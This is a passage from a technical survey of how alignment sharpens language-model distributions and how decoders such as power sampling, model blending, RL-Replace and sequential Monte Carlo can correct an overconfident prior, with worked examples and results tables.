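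Their first experiment used ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with images. They paired LLaVA-1.5-7B with an artificial reward that pointed to the wrong answer at a rate they controlled. They fitted the exponent α and the reward's weight on 200 questions and tested them on another 4,041. The model alone got 63.4% right when sampled and 66.1% when it always gave its top answer. The fitted combination generally did better than the model or the reward alone. The best α was close to zero when the reward was very accurate, because the decoder could then follow the reward, and larger when the reward was mediocre. The best α therefore depended on the reward's reliability, whereas a correction for overconfidence would depend only on the model.

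The second experiment combined four small models, most of them instruction-tuned, on GSM8K. Each model took a turn as the sampling model and generated up to 200 candidate responses. All four models then scored each response by its average log-probability per token. The table shows accuracy, averaged over different numbers of candidates, and the fitted weights on the scores from the sampling model and from Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four.

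| Model that drew the responses | Plain sampling | SLOP sampling | Most successful best-of-N | Weight on own score | Weight on Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 60.1% | 59.4% | −0.04 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 64.2% | 63.2% | −2.36 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 76.1% | 75.5% | 17.0 | 17.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 83.9% | 84.5% | 8.82 | 8.82 |

For the two weakest models, most of the weight went to Phi-3.5-mini, so much of the gain probably came from using a stronger model's scores. The scores are averages per token, so the weights must be converted to get exponents on whole responses. For responses of about 150 tokens, the weights on the models' own scores correspond to exponents of 0.99, 0.98, 1.11 and 1.05, from top to bottom. The last two sharpen the reference slightly, and the first two flatten it far less than a correction for overconfidence would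 require.

### Blending the pretrained and aligned models

With access to both models, a decoder can mix their predictions. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) proposes adding the logits of the aligned model, times λ, to those of the SFT model, times 1 − λ, at every token. If the aligned model is p1 ∝ p_sft exp(r/β), the same mixture over whole responses is

p_sft(x)^(1−λ) · p1(x)^λ ∝ p_sft(x) exp(λr(x)/β),

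so a λ of one half has the same effect as training with twice the KL penalty. Token by token, the equality is only approximate. The method doubles decoding time and memory, but it lets the user turn down the first tilt before applying a second one, which directly addresses double counting.

Blending reduces overconfidence but doesn't remove it. In the running example, mixing the pretrained and overconfident models this way gives the pretrained probabilities raised to the power 1 + 1.5λ. The exponent is 1 only at λ = 0, where the aligned model contributes nothing.

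Other blends have different aims. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) combines the base and aligned models during decoding to recover the variety that alignment removes while keeping the quality it adds. In *To Intervene or Not*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) generate text with a pretrained model and consult a small aligned model wherever the pretrained model's top token has a probability below 0.4. Their method, BlendIn, averages the two next-token distributions, giving more weight to the more confident model, and picks the most likely token. If the top probabilities are 0.35 for the pretrained model and 0.95 for the aligned model, the aligned model gets at least 73% of the weight, so overconfidence would increase its influence. On full test sets, BlendIn gained at most two percentage points over an earlier method that accepts the aligned model's token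 outright, and six of the nine comparisons showed no change. Gan, Li and Luo measured task performance, not calibration.

The best calibration results come from blending the weights of two models before decoding starts. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) interpolates between the parameters of a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version. This requires both sets of weights but no training, and the resulting single model takes no more compute to run than either original. For Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA, a merge with 70% of the weight on the tuned model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the tuned model. Its accuracy was 33.0%, higher than the pretrained model's 31.5% and the tuned model's 29.1%.

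As calibration improved, the merged models followed instructions less well. Toxicity also rose as the merge moved towards the pretrained model, although no merged model was less safe than the pretrained model itself. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend full safety testing of any merged model. Anyone who can merge the two models could also use the pretrained one directly as the prior, so merging makes sense mainly for tasks where the pretrained model's responses are unusable.

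### Sampling from a stated distribution

The remaining repair works without access to the weights or the token probabilities. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It answered A in all 200 calls. When asked in a single call to describe the distribution, it gave 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B.

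The error is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Across five such tasks, the average error was 0.52 for plain sampling and 0.43 for the best of seven reworded prompts, but only 0.03 when the model described the distribution. Raising the temperature could not solve the problem. On some tasks, the log-probabilities of the top two options differed by more than 14 nats, so restoring a 70–30 split would take a temperature of about 17, while the interface allows at most 2.

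The paper's survey experiment is a better test than asking a model to describe a distribution specified in the prompt, which is close to copying. Jang and colleagues compared GPT-4o with real answers to 100 Pew Research Center opinion questions. Sampling one answer for each of 100 simulated respondents gave an average error of 0.46, while asking the model directly what share of people would choose each answer gave 0.22. Even on the 25 questions where the model's stated shares were least accurate, their error was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for sampling.

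A decoder could use this by splitting the prior in two. If a(x) is the answer in response x, and s is the distribution over answers that the model states, the reference becomes

p_ref(x) = s(a(x)) · p1(x | a(x)).

An ordinary random-number generator picks the answer from s, the aligned model writes it up, and the reward then applies as usual. If the model stated 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the running example, C would again have a posterior of 47% on the flagged prompts. Jang and colleagues did not combine their method with a reward, so the combination remains a proposal.

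Correcting an aligned model's probabilities with the ones it states works only if the stated ones are accurate, and the evidence on that is mixed. The model may have read what share of a population gave each answer to a survey, but a prior over answers to a mathematics problem has to reflect the model's own chance of being right. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the percentages that the aligned Llama 3.1 70B stated were far worse calibrated than its option probabilities. The model must also be able to list the possible answers beforehand, which rules out most long responses. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) would gain little, because it has to weight partial texts, and a stated distribution over final answers gives no probabilities for them.

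## Whether alignment only sharpens the pretrained distribution

A single exponent can recover the pretrained prior p0 from the aligned distribution p1 only if alignment raised p0 to a power, so that p1 ∝ p0^γ. A user who knows γ can then undo the change without access to the pretrained model. Raising p0 to a power keeps the responses to a prompt in their original order of probability, and a graph of log p1 against log p0 would be a straight line with slope γ. If alignment moved some responses ahead of others, the points would not all fall on a line, and no exponent could restore the original order.

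The multiple-choice evidence is mixed. Adjusting a single temperature largely fixed the calibration of Anthropic's RLHF policy, as expected if alignment had only raised the pretrained probabilities to a power. But pretrained and aligned models often prefer different options, and raising probabilities to a positive power cannot change which option is most likely. For longer responses, the evidence consists of theories about what training should do and experiments that try to imitate a trained model by sharpening a pretrained one.

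### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, give a reason to expect a power. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Given two equally good responses, annotators may therefore choose the more conventional one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues call this typicality bias. They measure how typical a response is by its log-probability under the pretrained model, and write the reward as

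r(x) = r_true(x) + α log p0(x) + ε,

where r_true is the response's real usefulness, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. With p0 as the reference model, the optimum of RLHF is then

p1(x) ∝ p0(x) exp(r(x)/β) ∝ p0(x)^(1+α/β) exp(r_true(x)/β).

The noise multiplies every response by the same factor, so normalising the distribution cancels it. The sharpening exponent is γ = 1 + α/β, which is above 1 for any positive α and grows as β shrinks. The running example's exponent of 2.5 would arise if α were 1.5 times β and the annotators found A, B and C equally useful. Better reward models and optimisation would not remove the sharpening, because it comes from the annotators' choices.

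To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for the correctness and overall helpfulness of each response. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that had the same prompt and equal correctness ratings, and fitted a logistic model that predicts the more helpful response from the difference in log-probability. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the pretrained model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave 0.46 and 0.49.

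In four other preference datasets, the preferred response was more likely in 54% to 62% of pairs. This evidence is weaker because those pairs were not matched for correctness, and better responses may simply be more likely. One of the four, UltraFeedback, contains GPT-4's judgments instead of people's.

It would be easy to put these estimates straight into the formula, which with α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 gives an exponent of 6.7. But Zhang, Yu and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For a response of T tokens, the bias they measured is (α/T) log p0(x), and the exponent is

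γ = 1 + α/(βT).

At 200 tokens the exponent is only 1.03 with β = 0.1, or 1.29 with β = 0.01. Suppose one of two 200-token responses is likelier by 0.2 nats per token. The pretrained model's log-odds between them are 40 nats, and with β = 0.1 the bias adds 1.14. The exponent also depends on length, so no single power applies to responses of different lengths. HelpSteer is good evidence that the bias exists, but not that it is large enough to explain the overconfidence in calibration tests.

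The derivation gives a pure power only among responses that are equally useful, such as many possible jokes about coffee. When usefulness varies, raising p1 to the power 1/γ gives

p1(x)^(1/γ) ∝ p0(x) exp(r_true(x)/(γβ)).

The exponent removes the typicality bias and leaves the pretrained model tilted towards useful responses, with a penalty γ times as large as the one used in training. Many users would probably like this prior better than p0, but a decoder whose reward also measures usefulness would still count some of the evidence twice.

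### Concentrated optima without a typicality bias

Aligned models often return a narrow range of responses, which researchers call mode collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that ordinary rewards are enough to cause it. They describe a KL coefficient of β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that setting, if two responses are equally likely under the reference model but differ in reward by 0.1, a perfectly trained model would give the higher-reward one exp(100) times as often, or more than 10^43 times.

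This kind of concentration changes how responses rank by probability. By the odds formula, a less likely response overtakes a more likely one when its advantage in reward exceeds β times its disadvantage in log-probability. In one of their simulations, two groups of good responses had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and reference log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. The formula puts the crossing point at β = 0.25/1.90 = 0.13, and the trained policy did switch from the first group to the second as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10. Raising the policy's probabilities to a power cannot undo that switch, because undoing it requires the reward that caused it.

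The right-or-wrong rewards of RLVR have a different optimum, since they leave the odds between correct responses unchanged. Dymetman (2026) shows in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the pretrained model conditioned on being correct. In his example, the pretrained model gives five outputs probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct. The limit is 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0 and 0, so the two most likely outputs become impossible while the odds among the other three stay the same. Raising the pretrained distribution to a power above one would instead make those two outputs more likely and change the odds among the other three.

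In practice, RLVR often narrows the range of correct responses too. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. The optimal policy keeps the pretrained model's ratio between the two numbers, but across several values of β and random seeds, all runs except one ended up producing a single number. In most runs that number was 1, which was already more likely under the pretrained model.

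Dymetman traces such collapse to models that cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly. The training objective then ranks imperfect candidates, and a small β makes the share of correct outputs count for more than closeness to the pretrained model. In the five-output example, he compares a candidate that is correct 93% of the time and nearly preserves the ideal ratios with one that is correct 98% of the time but puts probability 0.88 on the third output. The second candidate scores higher once β falls below about 0.06, even though the third output was less likely than the second output under the pretrained model. Collapse can therefore favour a response that was not the most likely one under the pretrained model. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* attributes collapse to the choice of target. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement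 Learning* (2026) likewise attributes it to the objective of maximising expected reward, and argues that poor exploration and weak regularisation do not fully explain it.

### An exponent on responses is not a temperature on tokens

Even if alignment had only raised the probabilities of whole responses to a power, raising the sampling temperature would not undo it. To prove that the two operations differ, Karan and Du compare the probability of the next token under each.

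Let p(t) be the probability of token t at some point in the text, and p(c | t) the probability of a completion c after it. Sampling at a temperature of 1/γ gives t a weight of p(t)^γ. Raising whole responses to the power γ gives it a weight of

Σ p(t)^γ p(c | t)^γ = p(t)^γ · Σ p(c | t)^γ,

where the sum runs over all completions. The extra factor is 1 if only one completion is possible, and for γ above 1 it gets smaller as the probability spreads over more completions. A power on whole responses therefore favours tokens that lead to a few likely continuations over tokens that lead to many unlikely ones.

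In a two-token version of their example, the pretrained model gives *ab* a probability of 0.45 and *ba* and *bb* 0.275 each, and never produces *aa*. Squaring the probability of each whole response gives responses that start with *a* a total weight of 0.45² = 0.2025 and those that start with *b* a total of 2 × 0.275² ≈ 0.151, so *a* is the more likely first token. Squaring the probability of each token instead makes *b* more likely, because its weight as the first token is 0.55² = 0.3025, compared with 0.45² = 0.2025 for *a*.

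| Response | Pretrained model | Whole responses squared | Each token squared | Temperature of 2 applied to the "whole responses squared" model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.450 | 0.572 | 0.401 | 0.536 |
| ba | 0.275 | 0.214 | 0.300 | 0.232 |
| bb | 0.275 | 0.214 | 0.300 | 0.232 |

The last column shows an attempt to reverse the effect of alignment with a temperature of 2. One would expect this to work if alignment had squared the probabilities of whole responses, but it leaves ab at 0.536 instead of 0.45. Higher temperatures do not help, because they bring the first token closer to an even split but never put b ahead, as it was before alignment.

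An exact repair has to act on whole responses, and SLOP approximates this by reweighting complete candidates. Making the exact repair token by token would require summing over the completions of every possible next token, which is as hard as computing a twist function. Applying a temperature to each token is equivalent to the whole-response repair when each answer is a single token, as on multiple-choice tests, so a temperature that works on those tests may not recover the prior over essays or proofs.

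Raising the probabilities of whole responses to a power can change which token is most likely at a given point, as it did in the example. So if two models prefer different next tokens, that rules out a simple change of temperature but not a power on whole responses.

### Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of the sharpening account in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on mathematics problems, without SFT first, and then tried to reproduce the improvement by changing only how the pretrained model generates text. They tested on MATH-500 and 120 harder problems from the 2022–2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. For some tests they also used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B.

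One method was power sampling at γ = 4, with the same 8,192-token limit as the other methods. Another, RL-Replace, runs the pretrained and RL models side by side. It samples from the pretrained model except where the two models' most likely next tokens differ, in which case it takes the RL model's token. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that were correct.

| Test | Model | Pretrained, top token | Pretrained, sampled | Power sampling | RL-Replace | RL model |
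|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 85.3 | 84.4 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 74.6 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 46.8 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 57.5 | 59.3 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 27.1 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 21.0 | 22.9 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 25.4 | 26.3 |

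Power sampling recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500, and brought no consistent gain on AIME. Karan and Du's own results were much more favourable, with power sampling coming within a few points of GRPO on MATH-500.

Part of the difference probably comes from the baseline. Zhang, Lu and colleagues sampled from the pretrained model at a temperature of 0.6, which already sharpens its distribution moderately, so their figures measure only what power sampling adds beyond that. The sampler also performed poorly on long solutions. On AIME, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Ten revisions per block may be too few to reach the target distribution, or the target may favour repetitive text, to which language models often assign high probability. The experiment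 is therefore stronger evidence against power sampling in practice than against the claim that the RL model is close to a power of the pretrained one.

RL-Replace came much closer. Over all 120 AIME problems, it raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the RL model. It recovered 90.5% of the RL model's gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%), although only about 4% of the tokens came from that model. On MATH-500, it recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for the three models. These few tokens have large effects because each becomes part of the text the pretrained model continues. RL-Replace's responses averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly as long as the RL model's 6,504 and almost twice the pretrained model's 3,248.

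Every RL-Replace response on AIME began with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word. Forcing the pretrained model to start with that word and letting it write the rest raised its accuracy to 13.2%, an increase equal to 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The word probably leads into a kind of text in which the pretrained model reasons better, rather than adding to its mathematical knowledge.

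After the same opening, the later replacements added another 5.2 percentage points. To test whether sharpening alone could explain this gain, the researchers used the pretrained model's top token at those positions instead of the RL model's, which added only 1.5 points. Sharpening the pretrained model's next-token choices where the two models disagree therefore gives less than a third of the benefit, and the rest depends on choosing a token that the pretrained model ranked lower.

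A short list of words does not cover the useful changes either. In 38 successful responses to problems that the pretrained model had failed on all 16 attempts, three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. Words like "Wait", which often introduce a check of earlier steps, were a small minority. Forcing "Wait" at set points in the pretrained model's text lowered accuracy to 4.5%.

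Together, these results indicate that a change of temperature poorly describes what reinforcement learning did to these models. Reinforcement learning may still have acted like raising the probability of each whole response to a power, since that can also change how tokens are ranked, but the power-sampling results give this explanation little support.

The researchers then drew hundreds of responses per problem to see how many problems each method could solve at least once.

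| Model | Method | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Pretrained | 10.3 | 31.0 | 61.6 |
| | RL | 19.8 | 39.4 | 61.4 |
| | RL-Replace | 19.0 | 41.7 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Pretrained | 19.8 | 38.6 | 68.3 |
| | RL | 28.3 | 50.1 | 66.8 |
| | RL-Replace | 27.2 | 51.7 | 72.5 |

At 256 attempts, the smaller RL model no longer had an advantage over the pretrained one. RL-Replace solved 6.1 percentage points more problems than the RL model, with a confidence interval from 0.8 to 11.0. It also led the pretrained model by 5.9 points, but the confidence interval just includes zero. Using the RL model for 92% of whole responses and the pretrained model for the rest matched RL-Replace's accuracy on a single attempt, but reached only 61.5% at 256 attempts. The comparison gives each method the same number of attempts and ignores compute, which is higher for RL-Replace because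 it runs both models at every token.

Reinforcement learning improved some of the model's choices and also made its output less varied. These two effects can be at least partly separated, which is the study's most useful finding for a decoder that needs varied candidates. Among 16 responses to a problem, the pretrained model produced 15.6 different openings on average, the RL model 3.2 and RL-Replace 9.7. Flattening the RL model's distribution with an exponent is a cruder way to regain variety, because it also weakens the choices that made the model more accurate.

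These results all come from reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong check on mathematics, in models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Zhang, Lu and colleagues did not test preference training. Annotators reward tone, clarity and familiarity as well as correctness, so RLHF or DPO could sharpen more and reorder less, or reorder by different criteria. A similar experiment on a chat model and its pretrained version would help settle this.

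### Models that are too diverse

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found that some aligned models are too diverse, although both the typicality account and the theories of mode collapse suggest they would be too concentrated. The researchers compared four small instruction-tuned models, two Gemma and two Qwen, with people who had answered the same questions or solved the same programming problems.

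Their measure, the collision ratio, divides the probability that two responses from the model match by the probability that two responses from different people match. The model is too concentrated if the ratio is above 1 and too diverse if it is below 1. In the running example, two draws from the pretrained model give the same answer 46% of the time, and two from the overconfident model do so 73% of the time, so the overconfident model's collision ratio relative to the pretrained model is 1.6.

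On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while Qwen3.5-2B was close to 1. Exact matches are rare for programs, so the comparison used the similarity of the code's structure instead, and the median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Gemma models were again too concentrated, but both Qwen models were too diverse.

Qwen3.5-4B's output varied less than human output on the surveys and more on the programs. Matching human variety would require an exponent below 1 for the surveys and above 1 for the programs. The sizes of the two errors are not directly comparable because the measures differ, and the programming result depends on the decoding settings and excludes programs that do not parse.

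The study also does not show what alignment did to these models, because it compared them with people and not with their own pretrained versions. A pretrained Qwen model may already write more varied programs than programmers do. The result is still a reason not to flatten every aligned model by default. Further SFT on human responses moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions, but small amounts of data could move them further from 1. On one survey, the ratio for Qwen3.5-2B rose to 2.2 before it came back down. An exponent fitted before such training may be wrong afterwards, and one fitted on opinion questions may shift the variety of a model's programs in the wrong direction.

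## How an overconfident reference changes sequential Monte Carlo weights

A reference model's overconfidence is often not visible in the weights that sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) gives to its particles. Whether it is visible depends on which model the particles are sampled from and how the decoder estimates future reward.

### The weight at each step

Let x₁:ₜ be the first t tokens of a response, q the proposal and ψₜ the twist function. SMC needs a target for every partial length, and the usual choice is

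πₜ(x₁:ₜ) ∝ p_ref(x₁:ₜ) · ψₜ(x₁:ₜ).

At the last token ψ equals exp(r/β), which makes the final target the reward-tilted distribution. Now take a particle with the right weight for the target at t − 1 and add a token drawn from q. To have the right weight for the target at t, it needs the extra factor

wₜ = [p_ref(xₜ | x₁:ₜ₋₁) / q(xₜ | x₁:ₜ₋₁)] · [ψₜ(x₁:ₜ) / ψₜ₋₁(x₁:ₜ₋₁)].

The first bracket corrects for drawing the token from q instead of the reference model. The second measures how much the new token changes the estimated score of the finished text.

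When the incremental weights are multiplied over a whole response, each twist value except the last cancels, because it appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. With ψ₀ = 1, the product is p_ref(x)/q(x) · exp(r(x)/β), whatever the earlier twist values were. A poor twist function therefore doesn't change the final target, but it makes the algorithm copy and drop the wrong particles along the way, which matters a great deal when there are only a few particles.

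### When the reference model supplies the particles

Most decoders sample from the reference model itself, so its probabilities cancel out of the weight, as they do for complete responses. The weight then depends only on the reward term, and the model's overconfidence affects only which particles are sampled.

If each answer is a single token, A, B and C have weights of 1, 1 and 8 on the flagged prompts of the running example, whichever reference is used. But out of 1,000 particles, about 100 are C when sampled from the pretrained model, compared with about 10 when sampled from the overconfident one.

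The effective sample size (ESS) does not reveal this. As the number of particles grows, the ESS divided by that number approaches the square of the average weight divided by the average squared weight. This is 1.70²/7.30, or 40%, for the pretrained model and 1.07²/1.60, or 71%, for the overconfident one. The overconfident model's ESS is higher only because fewer of its particles carry the answer that the evidence favours, but anyone monitoring the ESS would conclude that this model gives the better sample. The ESS is even more misleading for small sets. Most sets of 16 particles from the overconfident model contain no C, so all the weights are equal and the ESS is 16, its maximum.

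Resampling can't help, because it only copies existing particles. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues warn that it evens out the weights but loses some diversity. They follow it with Metropolis–Hastings revisions, which add new text. But if the overconfident model writes the revisions, it will propose C about as rarely as before.

### The ideal twist is an expectation under the reference

The best twist function at a partial text is the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the reference model might complete it:

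ψ\*ₜ(x₁:ₜ) = Σ p_ref(rest | x₁:ₜ) · exp(r(x)/β).

Here the weights again depend on the reference model's probabilities. For a particle just before the answer on a flagged prompt, the ideal twist under the pretrained model is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.70. Under the overconfident model it is 1.07, barely above the 1.00 for a text that can only lead to A or B.

Suppose a rival prefix leads only to responses with a likelihood of 1.3, and the same number of particles hold each prefix. Resampling by ideal twists gives the running example's prefix 57% of the copies with the pretrained reference but 45% with the overconfident one, so most copies now go to the rival, the safe but mediocre continuation.

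The value 1.07 is correct for a decoder that will finish the text with the overconfident model, because that decoder has only a 1% chance of reaching C. The fault is in the prior, not the estimation, and the twist carries it back to the earlier tokens.

Overconfidence also makes the twist harder to estimate. Only the completions that end in C distinguish the prefix from an ordinary one. A decoder that estimates the twist by averaging over sampled completions needs about 9 samples from the pretrained model, but about 104 from the overconfident model, to reduce the standard error to the size of the twist's excess over 1.00. A network that learns the twist from such samples has the same problem, because completions that end in C are rare in its training data.

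### Learned twists and a check on the sampler

Summing over all completions is infeasible in practice, so a decoder has to learn its twists. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a network to do this with a method they call contrastive twist learning. At each length t, the method minimises the KL divergence from the true distribution of prefixes under the target to the distribution implied by the current twist. The training step raises the twist on prefixes taken from target samples and lowers it on prefixes that are already likely under the current twist. This direction of the KL divergence heavily penalises the network for giving a low value to a prefix that is common under the target. Zhao and colleagues chose it hoping that early errors would not prune prefixes that later turn out well.

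A decoder with a twist can also use it in the proposal, drawing each token with probability proportional to p_ref · ψₜ. In the running example, an exact twist would then produce C 7% of the time instead of 1%. This makes sampling much more efficient, but 7% is still the posterior under the overconfident prior, whereas a calibrated prior would give 47%.

The same paper offers a way to check how close a sampler comes to its target. If the sampler resamples at every step, the product of the average incremental weights from all the steps of a run is an unbiased estimate of the normalising constant Z, for any twist and any proposal. Since the logarithm is concave, the log of this estimate, averaged over many runs, is at most log Z, which gives a lower bound. For an upper bound, the researchers place one exact sample from the target among the particles and guarantee that a copy of it survives every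 resampling. The average log is then at least log Z. If the two bounds nearly meet, the sampler's output distribution must be close to the target, because the gap limits the sum of the KL divergences in both directions.

Zhao and colleagues tried this on small pretrained models. In one test, they tried to get a 33-million-parameter story model to produce stories that a classifier rated over 99% likely to be toxic. Plain sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts to find one. Sampling complete stories from the model and then weighting them generally found none. Resampling partial stories with learned twists eventually made the upper and lower bounds converge, and building the twists into the proposal did so with far fewer particles.

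Another test used GPT-2 Medium to continue "I bought this" as a one-star review. The target was the model's distribution multiplied by a classifier's probability of one star. The proposal built from the contrastive twist had a KL divergence from the target of 0.55 nats in one direction and 0.47 in the other. Direct training with PPO, an algorithm often used for RLHF, gave 1.04 and 0.87.

Contrastive learning did best on some tasks, but maximum likelihood did best on an infilling task, where the model had to write 15 tokens that led into 10 given ones. Ordinary generation gives exact samples for this task, because when the model writes 25 tokens, the first 15 are a correct draw given the last 10. A proposal trained directly on such samples by maximum likelihood had divergences of 13.3 and 4.9 nats, compared with 23.9 and 8.9 for the contrastive twist.

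The bounds test inference under a given reference model, so they cannot show that the reference itself is overconfident. The flagged prompts have a log Z of 0.53 with the pretrained reference and 0.065 with the overconfident one. Bounds that converged on 0.065 would correctly show that a sampler is accurate for the overconfident reference when it answers C 7% of the time. An exact sample would not expose the problem either. The natural way to get one is to draw an answer from the reference, simulate the checker, and keep the answer if the checker raises the flag, so the sample is exact only for the overconfident prior.

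### Paying for the pretrained prior with weights

If the aligned model q generates the candidates and the pretrained model p0 stays the prior, the first bracket of the weight is p0/q, which now reflects the aligned model's overconfidence.

| Answer | Pretrained model, p0 | Aligned model, q | Weight p0/q | Weight with the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.842 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.149 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
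| C | 0.1 | 0.0095 | 10.5 | 83.8 |

These weights restore the calibrated prior, at a price. Emara and colleagues prove that with many particles the ESS approaches a share 1/(1 + χ²) of their number, where

1 + χ² = Σ p0(x)²/q(x).

For the three answers this sum is 2.08, so one such choice leaves an ESS of 48%. The flag lowers the ESS further, to 4% with both corrections in the weights, because it favours the answer that the aligned model has made rare.

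Responses contain many choices, and if these are independent and equally distorted, their factors multiply. Ten such choices leave about one effective particle in 1,500 (1/2.08¹⁰). Even a χ² of 0.01 per token leaves only one in 145 after 500 independent tokens.

Emara and colleagues warn that the assumption of independence probably makes this decay too steep for real language models, in which the tokens so far largely determine the next ones. The ESS is also a pessimistic measure, since a few very large weights dominate it. The theorem that Loula and colleagues cite relates the number of particles to the KL divergence instead. Here that divergence is 0.24 nats per choice, or 2.4 after ten choices, and exp(2.4) is about 11. Eleven particles are probably too few, because the log-weights vary widely around their average, but ten choices probably require far fewer than the 1,500 implied by the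 ESS. By either measure, the number of particles needed grows exponentially with the number of choices.

The main reason to use SMC instead of weighting finished responses is that resampling along the way avoids most of this growth. Suppose a decoder runs 100 particles through the ten independent choices. Applying all the weights at the end gives an estimate of the normalising constant with a typical error of about 390%. Resampling after every choice reduces that error to about 34%, because each step starts again from equal weights.

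Resampling evens out the weights but leaves the particles with fewer distinct ancestors. After ten rounds with 100 particles, two randomly chosen survivors have nearly a one in five chance of descending from the same first-round particle, in which case they share all the text written before the first resampling. The chance is higher with fewer particles or more rounds, and the early part of the text may end up identical in every particle.

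The measured ESS can also be too high in this setting. If a set of particles contains no C, the weight of 10.5 never appears, and the measured ESS is about 79% instead of 48%. A decoder that resamples only when the ESS falls below half would then not resample.

The proposal must also give some probability to everything the target might produce. Ordinary sampling settings can break this condition, since many systems sample only from the most likely tokens and set the probability of the rest to zero. If C falls below the cut-off, it is never sampled, so reweighting cannot recover it.

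Weighting one model's text towards another works when the two are close enough, as in the speed-up method by Emara and colleagues. They found that, to draft for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a 3-billion-parameter model suited SMC better than the 0.5-billion-parameter one that suited ordinary speculative decoding. The larger draft model is slower, but its better proposals outweighed the lost speed. They prove error bounds for a single round of weighting and leave the accumulated error over many rounds to future work. They did not test an aligned model as the proposal for its own pretrained version, so it is unknown how fast the ESS would fall for such a pair.

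### Particle filtering with process reward models

The best-known SMC decoders for mathematics draw from the reference model, which takes less computation. *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) uses a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution rather than only the final answer. It treats the language model as the prior over the next step and the score as the probability that the step is acceptable. Each particle's chance of being copied rises with its score, and the language model's probabilities do not enter the weights.

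All four reference models were instruction-tuned. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. Best-of-N and particle filtering used the reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and a budget of 64 responses.

| Reference model | MATH500, top token | MATH500, best-of-N | MATH500, particle filtering | AIME 2024, top token | AIME 2024, particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 26.8 | 46.6 | 59.6 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
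| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.9 | 58.6 | 74.4 | 6.6 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 70.0 | 82.6 | 85.4 | 10.0 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 79.6 | 83.0 | 87.0 | 16.6 | 23.3 |

Particle filtering still works with an aligned reference. The gain over best-of-N is largest for the two general-purpose Llama models. Puri and colleagues did not try pretrained versions, so it is unknown whether those would have gained more. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) also evaluates instruction-tuned models (Llama, Qwen and Phi).

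Puri and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.8. The weights don't correct for this, so their actual prior was each model's distribution with its next-token probabilities raised to the power 1.25 and renormalized.

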